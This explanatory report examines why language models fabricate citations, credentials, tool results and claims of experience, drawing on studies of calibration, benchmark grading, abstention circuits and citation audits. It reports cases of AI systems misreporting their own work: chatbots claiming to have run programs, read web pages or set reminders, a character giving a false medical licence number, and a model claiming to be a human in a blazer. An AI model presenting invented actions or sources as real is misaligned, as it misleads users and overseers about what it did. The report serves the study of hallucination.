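# Why language models fabricate citations, credentials and tool results

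## What is a fabricated authority signal?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes support what they write with evidence that does not exist. In ordinary use, they have invented citations, the results of running programs, professional licences and human experiences.

At least 53 papers at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference, cited works that do not exist, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026). The reviewers had missed these citations.

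*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes an exchange in which a user gave a free chatbot eleven numbers and asked which of them add up to 389. The chatbot wrote a short program to find the answer, followed by two solutions that it presented as the program's output. It could not run programs, and each solution contained a number that was not on the user's list.

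In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies, whose website lets people talk to chatbot characters. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) alleges that a character called Emilie told a state investigator that its Pennsylvania medical licence number was PS306189, which is not a valid number.

Anthropic, which develops Claude, let a version of the model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the model at one point claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

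### Definition

An authority signal is anything in an answer, other than its content, that gives a reader reason to trust it, such as a citation, a credential, a tool result or a claim of experience. The signal is fabricated if the source or credential does not exist, or if the action or experience never happened. This definition does not depend on the model's inner workings, so calling a signal fabricated does not imply that the model lied. Whether a model in some sense represents a reference as false is a separate question.

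"Hallucination" is the more familiar word. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, applies it to any output that looks plausible but contains invented or inaccurate information, so it also covers wrong dates and garbled summaries. The term "fabricated detail" is closer to the meaning here. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) defines it as concrete content that requires evidence the model did not receive. Refusals can also contain such content. Sethi and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models tools that returned unusable data and counted a response as dishonest if it declined the task by citing a policy or limitation that did not exist.

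This report treats a footnote and a blazer together mainly because a model can invent either with little effort. A person earns a medical licence over many years, while a model writes a licence number as easily as any other string of characters. Fabrication seems to be more common where it is easy. O'Brien and colleagues looked at conversations in which users expected abilities that the chatbot lacked. It openly refused in 62.9% of the conversations where users wanted an image or another non-text product, but in only 25.3% of those where they expected it to read something on the internet. A summary of a web page is easier to fake in text than an image is. The true gap may be smaller, because the rules for selecting the image requests favoured conversations with refusals.

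Checking takes more work, because the reader has to leave the answer and search a library catalogue, consult a register or run the program. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes invented references as correctly formatted, suited to their context and nearly indistinguishable from real ones until someone looks them up. The blazer is an exception, because anyone who knows that the shopkeeper is a program can dismiss it at once. Other claims of experience are less obviously false. OpenAI's o3 has sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, which a programmer could easily mistake for a loose description of something real.

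The signal also makes the rest of the answer seem more credible. A programmer who believes that an assistant has consulted the official documentation or tested its code has a reason to check the rest of the answer less carefully. Shao cites research in which users based their trust on fluency, tone and perceived authority and often overlooked accuracy, but says the persuasive power of hallucinations in particular is speculative and needs testing.

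### What does not count as fabrication

An answer can be wrong without containing a fabricated signal. Another user of the free chatbot asked for the effective temperature of the Earth and received a worked calculation ending at about 0.6 kelvin, when the usual result is roughly 255. The physics was badly wrong, but the chatbot didn't invent a source to support it. A correct answer can also come with a fabricated signal. For a few lines of beginner's Python, a model can often state the right output from familiarity with similar examples. If it presents that output as the result of running the code when no code ran, it has fabricated evidence for a correct answer.

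Fabrication and ordinary error are hardest to tell apart when a reference is partly wrong. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes a reference to a paper that does not exist from a reference to a real paper with the wrong authors, title, year or other details. A wrong year alone is an ordinary error, because the reader can still find the paper. If the authors, title and journal are all wrong, it is doubtful that the reference still refers to anything. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, ask whether a reference corresponds to any existing work. That is a sensible test, although someone must still judge how much of a reference can be wrong before it stops corresponding. This difficulty arises in practice. Of 100 faulty citations from the NeurIPS papers, 66% were total fabrications, but all 100 had several wrong details.

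Citing a real source that does not support the claim is a different failure. In February 2025 Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as if it were factual. Readers could open that article and had a chance to see the joke, which they could not do with an invented article.

A model can also claim to have read a real page that it never opened. One user gave the free chatbot a link to some software documentation. The chatbot had no internet access, but it replied with "key points from the linked website", which described a different method from the one on the page. This case belongs with invented tool results rather than invented citations, because the page existed and the chatbot only pretended to read it. A check that confirms only that the link works would miss the fabrication.

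Role-play that the user asked for does not count either. Someone who requests a story told by a surgeon expects the surgeon's qualifications to be imaginary, so no one is misled. Emilie is a harder case. The website described the character with the words "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient", and the investigator chose it from a list, which looks like consent to a fiction. But he then described feeling sad, empty and tired, and asked whether the character held a licence in his home state. The reply included a licence number, which referred to a public register outside the story. The National Law Review describes the wider issue as whether an AI character can cross from role-play into conduct that the law regulates as medicine, and suggests that disclaimers may not be enough if the court accepts the state's theory. The definition used here depends only on whether the user wanted the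 false statement as fiction, or asked about the real world and received fiction in reply. By that standard the licence number is fabricated, even though the user picked the character.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Training happens in stages, and explanations of fabrication differ partly in which stage they hold responsible.

The first stage of training is text prediction, also known as pre-training. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of the token that came next, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares the result to an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine, and points out that a model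 needs some grasp of multiplication to continue a worked solution to 347 × 28. The model learns what a bibliography looks like and how doctors introduce themselves in the same way. The training objective measures only how well the model predicts the text, so a false sentence in a document counts as much as a true one.

A model at this point is a base model. It can already serve as a crude assistant if its input looks like a transcript of a conversation between a user and a helper, because the most likely continuation is a helpful reply. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2021 by putting fourteen sample conversations before the user's question.

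Developers then shape the model into an assistant or agent through post-training, which is all the training that follows text prediction. Part of this training is usually imitation of good example answers. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

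Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an assistant using scores based on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. They cannot judge the millions of answers that training requires, so developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. In the usual formula, if one answer scores d points more than another, the predicted probability that people prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of one point means about 73%. Training then shifts the assistant towards answers that the preference model scores highly. The preference model has no direct way to learn from people's choices about anything they could not see or did not check.

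Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model for a correct final result, whatever steps led to it. It suits tasks with an answer that a program can verify, such as a math problem with a known solution or software that must pass a set of tests. The model may write a long chain of thought, the reasoning before its answer, but a purely outcome-based score ignores that reasoning. The model therefore gets the same reward for the right number even if it invented a calculation along the way.

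### How a tool call works

A language model by itself can only write text. Anthropic's developer guide *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". When an assistant searches the web or runs a program, other software, called the harness, does the work and passes text to and from the model.

Suppose a user asks about the weather in London. The harness gives the model the question and a description of the available tools, such as a get_weather function that needs a location. The model writes a tool call, a structured request containing the function's name and the word "London". The harness recognises the request, runs the function and adds the returned value to the conversation as text. It then sends the conversation back to the model, which writes either another request or the final answer. OpenAI's *function calling* guide goes through the same steps with a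 toy horoscope function, which the developer's program calls before passing the result back to the model.

So a returned result reaches the model as text, and text is what the model produces. Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson in a course on building agents, shows what can follow. Its instructions tell the model to work in a cycle of thought, action and observation, where the observation is the tool's result. The model duly wrote a request for the London weather. It then kept going and wrote the observation as well, partly cloudy and 12°C, followed by a final answer based on it. No weather service had received a request. The remedy in the lesson is to make generation stop just before the word "Observation", run the function and insert its real output. (The stand-in function in the lesson reports sunshine and low temperatures.)

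A harness that lets the model keep writing after a tool request can make this habit produce invented results regularly. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested agents in a harness that accepted a tool request and a final answer in the same output. If both were present, the harness took the final answer and ended the task without running the tool. Of 469 records from commercial models in which no tool ran, 462 contained both a request and a final answer. Gurram attributes the fabrication to the model and harness together, and this evidence supports that view.

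Many current systems put tool results in a separate type of message that the harness supplies, but a model can still falsely claim in ordinary prose that it ran the tests and they passed. The free chatbot that O'Brien and colleagues studied had no tools, but it told one user that it had set a reminder for a phone call. A model can also make up a value when a tool runs but returns something empty or corrupted.

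### Three accounts of the cause

The plausible completion account holds that models fabricate because they predict likely text where they lack knowledge. References follow a regular pattern. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* explains that a model that has processed millions of academic papers can produce a well-formatted citation, with a plausible venue, for a paper that doesn't exist.

According to the reward account, models learn to fabricate in post-training because graders give higher scores to answers that look well supported. If a grader favours answers that include a source or a test report but does not check it, an invented one raises the score as much as a real one.

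According to the role account, the model writes what a human in its role would say, including things true only of humans. Marks and colleagues argue that a model playing an assistant draws on personas, or characters, learned from its training text. Many of those are people with bodies, careers and clothes.

Different accounts can explain different cases. An obscure reference might come from text prediction, a false test report from reward and a blue blazer from a human role. More than one account can also apply to the same sentence. When a model in the role of a psychiatrist gives a licence number, the role could explain why it gives one, and text prediction could explain the particular digits.

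## Why does a model invent an answer instead of saying it does not know?

In May 2025 researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai, and told it to answer only if it knew. Over three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses this exchange to introduce two arguments. The first is about text prediction and gives the plausible completion account a mathematical basis. The second is about grading and is a simple version of the reward account, in which guessing scores better than abstention (saying "I don't know" instead of answering).

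### Why good text prediction leads to false statements

The argument about prediction goes back to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024). A model that predicts text well does not necessarily generate true statements. One of the paper's examples is a sentence reporting that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at Salumeria last Tuesday. People write such sentences, so a model that predicts text well has to give them a reasonable probability. When it generates text, it will therefore sometimes report what a particular person had for lunch, and the report will almost always be false.

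The proof depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gave a 30% chance. Kalai and Vempala call a language model calibrated, roughly, if the statements it produces with a given probability appear about that often, on average, in real text. Training a model to predict text pushes it towards calibration, because if its probabilities were systematically too high or too low, rescaling them would improve its predictions.

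Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, and nothing else about a person reveals the date. The training text gives some people's birthdays, and more text from the same source would give other people's. A calibrated model therefore has to assign some probability to birthdays it has never seen. Its training text doesn't indicate the right date for any of these people, so nearly all of that probability goes to wrong dates.

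A method from Alan Turing uses facts seen only once to estimate the chance that the next fact will be new. That chance is roughly the share of observations that have occurred exactly once. For example, a birdwatcher who has seen many of the species on her list only once has probably missed many others.

Suppose the training text states a birthday 100 million times, and 20 million of those statements are the only mention of that person's birthday. About 20% of the birthday statements in further text would then be about people whose birthdays are new to the model. A calibrated model that had memorised every date in its training text would still make about 20% of its birthday statements about such people. It would get 364 out of 365 of those statements wrong, so about 19.9% of all its birthday statements would be false.

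The guaranteed minimum is slightly lower. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the published version of the later work, contains a theorem that subtracts about 0.5 percentage points for the limited number of possible dates and, with 100 million statements, about 1.5 points for chance variation. That leaves 18%, minus any reduction due to the model's miscalibration.

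The model in the example gets all the once-mentioned birthdays right. Its errors are about people whose birthdays were not in its training data, and the number of once-mentioned birthdays only indicates how many such people to expect.

Kalai and Vempala assume that each document contains at most one fact of the relevant kind, that the training text contains no falsehoods, that there are far more plausible false statements than true ones, and that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others. They call the last assumption the most important. It fails where there are patterns to learn. For example, if many people ate the same lunch in the same place every day, a model could learn their habits and invent less.

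Publications are rarely mentioned only once, since they appear on their authors' web pages, in indexes and in other papers' reference lists. Kalai and Vempala therefore conclude that the result does not explain invented references, because prediction creates no statistical need for them. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model's parameters have to store a great deal besides article titles.

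### Generating valid text and recognising it

Kalai and his later co-authors extended the argument from arbitrary facts to errors in general. They showed that if a calibrated model is bad at telling valid statements from false ones, it must generate some false statements.

They imagine a test in which half the items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are false but plausible statements chosen at random. Call the number of possible valid statements V and the number of possible false ones E. The base model takes the test by labelling a statement valid if it gives that statement a probability above 1/E. Kalai and colleagues prove that

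error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

where the error rate is how often the model generates a false statement, and the misclassification rate is how often it mislabels an item on the test. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates statements that it rates above 1/E and how often such statements occur in the training distribution.

The factor of two comes from the two kinds of mistake the model can make on the test:

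- It can label a false statement valid. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the test, because the false ones share half of it equally. The model labels one valid only if it would generate it with a probability above 1/E, which is at least twice as much.
- It can label a valid statement false. Suppose such statements make up 20% of real text, and so 10% of the test. A calibrated model also has to place about 20% of its own output on statements it rates below the threshold. Valid statements can absorb at most V/E of that, and the rest goes to false ones.

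The birthday example fits this inequality. The model can do no better than chance at recognising the right date for the 20% of birthdays it has never seen, so its misclassification rate over the whole test is about 10%, which doubles to about 20%. In the version of the theorem that includes questions, V/E becomes 2/364, because each question has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. Subtracting this gives an error rate of at least about 19.5% minus δ.

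The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, that the set of plausible statements is finite and, in the version with questions, that users ask the same mix of questions as the training data contain. The inequality is only informative if false statements greatly outnumber valid ones. V/E is too large for a yes-or-no question, and a separate theorem covers multiple choice. Kalai and colleagues illustrate that theorem with the trigram models of the 1980s, which predicted each word from the previous two. In their example, the model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence beginning with "He", choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". Its prediction depends only on "out of" in both cases, so if the two sentences are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time.

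The trigram model fails because it cannot represent the relevant part of the sentence, not because it lacks facts. Current models can have similar trouble. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which has one. Models receive words as tokens, here D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons before it answers, spelled the word out letter by letter and got it right. Kalai and colleagues suggest that invented references may also come from a model being poorly suited to the task, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

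Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the problem. A model trained to predict text learns how often the writers of that text abstained, but what they didn't know differs from what the model doesn't know. In the theorem's idealised setting, a calibrated model asked about an unseen person abstains as often as the text does and guesses the rest of the time.

Kalai and colleagues stress that errors are inevitable only for base models, so none of this applies directly to the assistants people use. A program that answered a fixed list of questions, did arithmetic and said "I don't know" to everything else would never invent anything, though it would be useless for predicting text. Post-training can move a model in that direction by giving up some calibration. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and noticeably worse afterwards.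 The remaining question is why post-training has not removed more of the guessing.

### How grading rewards a guess

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A model that has probability p of being right scores p on average if it answers and 0 if it abstains. Answering therefore scores higher on average whenever p is above zero, so even guessing a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, is better than saying "I don't know".

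A penalty for errors changes this. Suppose a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold between 0 and 1. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. A model that is 60% sure expects 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 from answering, so it should abstain. (The 2025 preprint gives this penalty as 2, which is a misprint.) The same model should answer if errors cost less:

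| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score for answering at p = 0.6 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | Abstain |

Giving a fraction t of a point for abstaining, with no penalty for errors, creates the same incentive. Human exams have long used such rules. Older versions of the American SAT deducted points for wrong answers and included this rule in the instructions. Kalai and colleagues propose that tests of language models likewise state the penalty in each question.

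The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, and declined 2.6%. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined 63.2%. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each correct answer earned one point and each error subtracted one, it would score −56.2 per hundred questions, against −4.8 for GPT-5-mini. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining and answered 21.8% correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its accuracy was therefore lower in the ordinary test because it declined to guess, not because it knew less.

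Most tests of language models reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks used by four popular leaderboards in June 2025. Nine marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". These included GPQA (graduate-level science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500 expert questions).

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a reply that does not meaningfully help the user gets 3 or 4 points, while a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. So even on WildBench, an honest "I don't know" could score lower than a partly invented answer.

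This kind of scoring can also discourage developers from adopting a remedy that works. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, which looks worse on a leaderboard. But when the scoring subtracted a point for each error, its average score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

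In the same experiment, when the question spelled out the arithmetic, the models abstained more often as the penalty for an error rose, but not often enough. When the penalty was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering. To use the rule, a model has to estimate its chance of being right, and these models were too confident.

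### Inside the model

The theory treats a model as a set of probabilities and does not describe how it decides to answer. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of the network involved in that decision. They studied ten models from five families, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the questions were unanswerable, either because they concerned unsolved problems or future events or because they came with a passage that lacked the necessary information.

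A model scores every possible next token before it writes one. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among 17 tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Unknown". A positive margin means the model is about to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

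The margin helped distinguish answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Given one of each, it was higher for the answerable question about 81% of the time on average. But it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, and the models tended to answer those anyway. The share with a positive margin ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma model.

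To find the components responsible, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, then applied pressure to open all the gates or close them all. The components whose gates resisted this pressure, a median of 5.2% of those examined, form what the researchers call the commit-abstain circuit. Components that promote answering were concentrated in earlier layers. Those that promote abstention came later and were often too weak to reverse the earlier push toward answering.

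Interventions support part of this account. Strengthening the abstention components up to threefold reduced the rate at which the models answered unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but increased the rate at which they declined answerable ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. Strengthening the answering components instead raised the first rate to 41.8% and lowered the second to 21.0%. Extreme strengthening of the answering components could almost eliminate abstention on answerable questions, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstention components were strengthened a thousandfold.

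Removing either group of components in the circuit, however, made the models answer more often overall. This was expected for the abstention components, whose removal changed 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. Removing the answering components should have made the models abstain more, but it changed 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. The explanation is that the method counts a component as promoting answers if it pushes harder towards answering on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Such a component helps the model tell the two apart, so without it the model answers more indiscriminately.

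Nguyen and colleagues also trained a small classifier that uses the activity of these components to decide when to abstain. It made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often than the models' own margin did, and reduced needless abstention from 32.0% to 12.7%. The components therefore contain some information about whether a question can be answered that is lost when the network adds their contributions together.

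Earlier work cited by Nguyen and colleagues identified circuits that recognise entities such as people and places, and found that hallucinations result when these circuits misfire. A model could plausibly give an answer because it recognises a person's name, even if it has few facts about them. This would explain cases like Kalai's birthday better than the commit-abstain study does, because that study covers only unanswerable questions, not wrong answers to answerable ones.

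### Objections and replies

The theorems rest on unrealistic assumptions. Real training text contains mistakes, a single document can hold hundreds of facts, and people do not ask questions in the proportions in which the answers appear online. Kalai and colleagues reply that errors in the data and unfamiliar questions should lead to more hallucination, so a minimum that holds under ideal conditions is still informative. Their reply supports the claim that the problem exists, but the exact percentages remain unreliable as predictions. The 20% in the birthday example applies to statements that a base model generates in the same mix as its training text. It does not mean that an assistant will answer one in five of users' birthday questions wrongly. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely confirm the relationship between hallucination, calibration and facts mentioned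 only once.

Others think the theory does not go far enough. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, argue that every computable model must hallucinate, whatever its training. Their main proof lists all models and all questions, and defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than what the first model replies, and so on down the list. Every model is then wrong at least once. (They also claim infinitely many failures for each model, but the printed proof uses an indexing rule that reaches each model only once.)

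The construction counts any reply other than the designated answer as a hallucination, including "I don't know". It therefore shows that no model can answer everything, not that a model must make things up. In its summary for general readers, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI replies that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Mohsin and colleagues argue more convincingly that a model of finite size cannot store an unlimited number of unrelated facts.

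Web search reduces how often a model has to choose between guessing and abstaining, because the model can look up facts such as birthdays instead of remembering them. Kalai and colleagues accept that search reduces hallucination. But searches sometimes find nothing, and a grader that marks answers only right or wrong still rewards guessing over abstaining when that happens. Search also does little for errors such as miscounted letters, and some questions have no answer to find.

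The weakest part of the theory is the link between benchmarks and training. The arithmetic shows which behaviour earns the highest score, but not that developers trained their models to earn it. Kalai and colleagues answer that developers in effect optimise benchmark scores throughout their work, including when they select data and algorithms, and they note that Google and OpenAI publish results on many of the benchmarks in the survey. This makes it credible that benchmarks push models towards guessing, but how strongly is unknown, because their experiment changed the instructions given to finished models, not their training. A direct test would train two copies of a model under different scoring rules and compare how often they guess.

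Grading probably slows progress against hallucination, but some evidence suggests that the pressure it puts on models to guess is not overwhelming. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini while right-or-wrong benchmarks dominated, and the model still declined to answer most SimpleQA questions. Hallucination rates have also fallen substantially since the early models, and several post-training methods, including RLHF, have helped reduce them.

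### Why the invention looks like evidence

Both arguments explain why a model might give a false answer, but neither explains why it would support that answer with a false source. In the theorems, an error is any plausible response that contains a falsehood, so a wrong birthday counts as one error whether or not the model attributes it to an obituary that nobody wrote.

When a user asks for a reference, the reference is the answer, so the theory applies to an invented reference as it does to an invented date. But many fabricated authority signals are additions that nobody requested. The user who asked a chatbot which of eleven numbers add up to 389 did not ask to see a program's output, and the chatbot could have guessed without inventing one.

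The grading argument does not explain why a chatbot would invent a program's output. If only the final answer counts, the chatbot loses no points by admitting that it ran no program. Inventing the output raises its score only with the kind of grader described in the reward account. Text prediction offers a different explanation, because in the training text output often follows a program and a footnote often follows a factual claim. The theorems about missing facts do not address this pattern, which concerns the usual form of documents.

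## Where do invented citations come from, and how common are they?

When a user asks for a reference and the model doesn't have one, the model can say so or make one up. Invented references are relatively easy to count, because a researcher can search an index for the title. Their errors also give some clues about how the model produced them.

### How a fake reference is composed

A paper at NeurIPS 2025 cited an article by Alex Brown and James Wilson called "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection". Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, searched Google Scholar and other major databases and found no such article. Each part of the reference is believable by itself:

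- The authors have common English names. People with those names exist, but nothing links any of them to this article.
- The title joins two real research topics, watermarking and the protection of source code. "Adaptive" could describe almost any technique.
- The journal, the *Journal of Software Engineering*, has a generic name that resembles those of several real journals.
- The year, 2023, is a natural date for a source in a 2025 paper.

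The reference has no volume, page numbers or DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), any of which would have made it easier to check.

A model can write a citation without remembering any particular article. References follow a rigid format, and the same authors and journals appear in thousands of them. Only the title has to be new, and the model can make one up from the subject of the request.

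Other fakes contain more real information. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, lawyers filed a brief that cited seven nonexistent court decisions. A US federal appeals court ruling, *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (Elrod, 2026), describes one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. The airline is real, and Patrick Higginbotham, supposedly one of the judges, is a real judge who sometimes sits on the court that supposedly issued the decision. The volume and page number lead to a real decision in a different case.

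A citation can also have a real title and venue but entirely wrong authors. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, describes one whose listed authors were all prominent in the field but had not written that paper, or any other paper together that year.

Models seem to favour names they have seen often. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, found that authors named in hallucinated references were 22.2% less likely to match an existing researcher than those named in real references. Those who did match had 68.8% more publications than authors in comparable real references.

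### How often models invent references

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports an audit in which ten commercial models received the same requests for references in four academic fields. A program looked up the resulting 69,557 references in three databases and scored the best match for each out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title and 20 each for the authors and year. For its headline results, the paper counts every reference that scored below 80 as hallucinated, which gives rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

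These rates overstate how many references do not exist. A model with web search checked 75 references that had scored between 65 and 79 and found that 71 were real. Counting every reference in that score range as real lowers the rates to between 9.3% for GPT-5-mini and 23.8% for Kimi K2.5. Even those rates may be slightly high, because 8 of 75 references with lower scores were also real.

Xu and colleagues found much higher rates for some models. They asked 13 models for lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 areas of computer science. They counted a reference as invalid if their searches found no closely matching title. Half of the 331,809 references failed this test, and the researchers confirmed 392 of the 400 failures they checked by hand. The rate of invalid references was 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 21.8% for Claude Sonnet 4, 50.9% for GPT-5 and 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B.

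The two studies agree on some models but not on others. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 14.2% in the benchmark and 14.0% in the audit, using the audit's more lenient threshold. Llama 4 Maverick's rates were 45.8% and 11.8%. Requiring a fixed number of references probably raised the benchmark's rates, because a model that could not produce enough real papers had to either invent some or disobey the instructions. Xu and colleagues describe their results as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of rates in ordinary use.

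In 2023 researchers found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Newer models do not always fabricate less than their predecessors. Under the audit's lenient threshold, the rate fell from 16.7% for GPT-4o-mini to 9.3% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 19.2% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 22.8% for Haiku 4.5. Neither study included the strongest models of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

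### Why models misremember published work

The bound based on facts mentioned only once does not explain most invented references, though Kalai and Vempala make an exception for very recent work that few other documents yet mention. They also argue that consulting a database would help a model, even if the database were built entirely from its training text. If so, the model had access to the information during training, and its errors must come from failing to retain it and then answering anyway.

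The measured rates fit this explanation, since models do worse on literature they have probably seen less of. By the audit's strict threshold, 26.6% of references in language processing and AI were hallucinated, compared with 50.1% in structural engineering, where more research is behind paywalls. The audit also cites an experiment in which GPT-4o fabricated 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28% to 29% on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder. In economics, GPT-3.5 became less reliable as requests became more specialised.

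Citations to recent publications are also less reliable. Requests for "recent and influential" work produced a fabrication rate of 74.1%, compared with 55.0% for "seminal and foundational" work, and all ten models had a higher rate for recent work. Both rates exceed the audit's overall rate of 42%, so this comparison must cover only some of the references. In the benchmark, the share of invalid references rose from 27.6% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. Some of this increase was unavoidable, since a model cannot have learned about papers published after its training ended.

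A remembered reference should also reappear when someone repeats the question, while an invented one may change. In the audit, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three attempts matched a real publication, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once.

Larger models made fewer errors than smaller ones from the same family, which would fit with limited capacity being part of the cause. Under the lenient threshold, the rate was 11.8% for Llama 4 Maverick and 18.0% for the smaller Llama 4 Scout. GPT-5-mini's rate was about half that of GPT-5-nano. But these are only two pairs of models.

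The audit concludes that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent new ones. Of the references below the strict threshold, 58.3% were in a group that was mostly real, and another 31% looked like corrupted versions of real titles. Only 6% resembled nothing in the databases. But a made-up title in a crowded field will resemble some real title by chance, so the 31% probably includes some inventions.

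Poor memory explains where a model is likely to go wrong, but not why it gives a reference anyway. A comparison of two OpenAI models suggests that post-training affects this. Given the same requests, GPT-4o-mini produced 6,519 real references and 1,305 unmatched ones by the lenient threshold. GPT-5-mini produced about half as many real references (3,224) and about a quarter as many unmatched ones (331). It seems to have improved partly by giving shorter lists, much as it declined to answer most SimpleQA questions.

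The plausible completion account fits this pattern best. Reward may affect whether a model stops when it runs out of references it knows, but the audit offers little evidence that models habitually add citations to make their answers look better supported. When the researchers asked about the same topics without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation, though their deliberately strict search program could have missed vaguer claims such as "studies show". The role account adds little, because a request for a reading list has the same answer whether a human or a machine replies.

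### Invented quotations

Models also invent quotations that nobody asked for, which are harder to explain by poor memory alone. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests, most of which no one could satisfy as written. One request falsely assumed that certain 64-byte memory writes on Intel-compatible processors are atomic, meaning that no other part of the processor can see them half finished. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B attributed to the Intel manual a statement that such a write "is guaranteed to be atomic on all current Intel-64 processors", then wrote a program that depended on this guarantee.

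The request was only for code. The quotation could come from text prediction, since technical writers often quote the manual to support claims about processors. It could also come from training that rewarded answers with such support. One example is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

When a user asked the same model to implement the "Hirsch-Tanaka succinct suffix DAG", an algorithm that does not exist, the model described it in the style of a research paper and credited it to a mixture of real and invented authors. All 17 models hallucinated in response to this request, which supplied the false name.

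Larger models are only somewhat better at recognising that a plausible name is fictional. Dasu and colleagues compared models of up to 7 billion parameters with models of at least 80 billion. The hallucination rate fell from 84% to 32% on requests that were theoretically impossible, but only from 88% to 61% on requests that named plausible but nonexistent software. A model can often work out that a task is impossible, but it has no comparable way to work out that a sensibly named package was never published.

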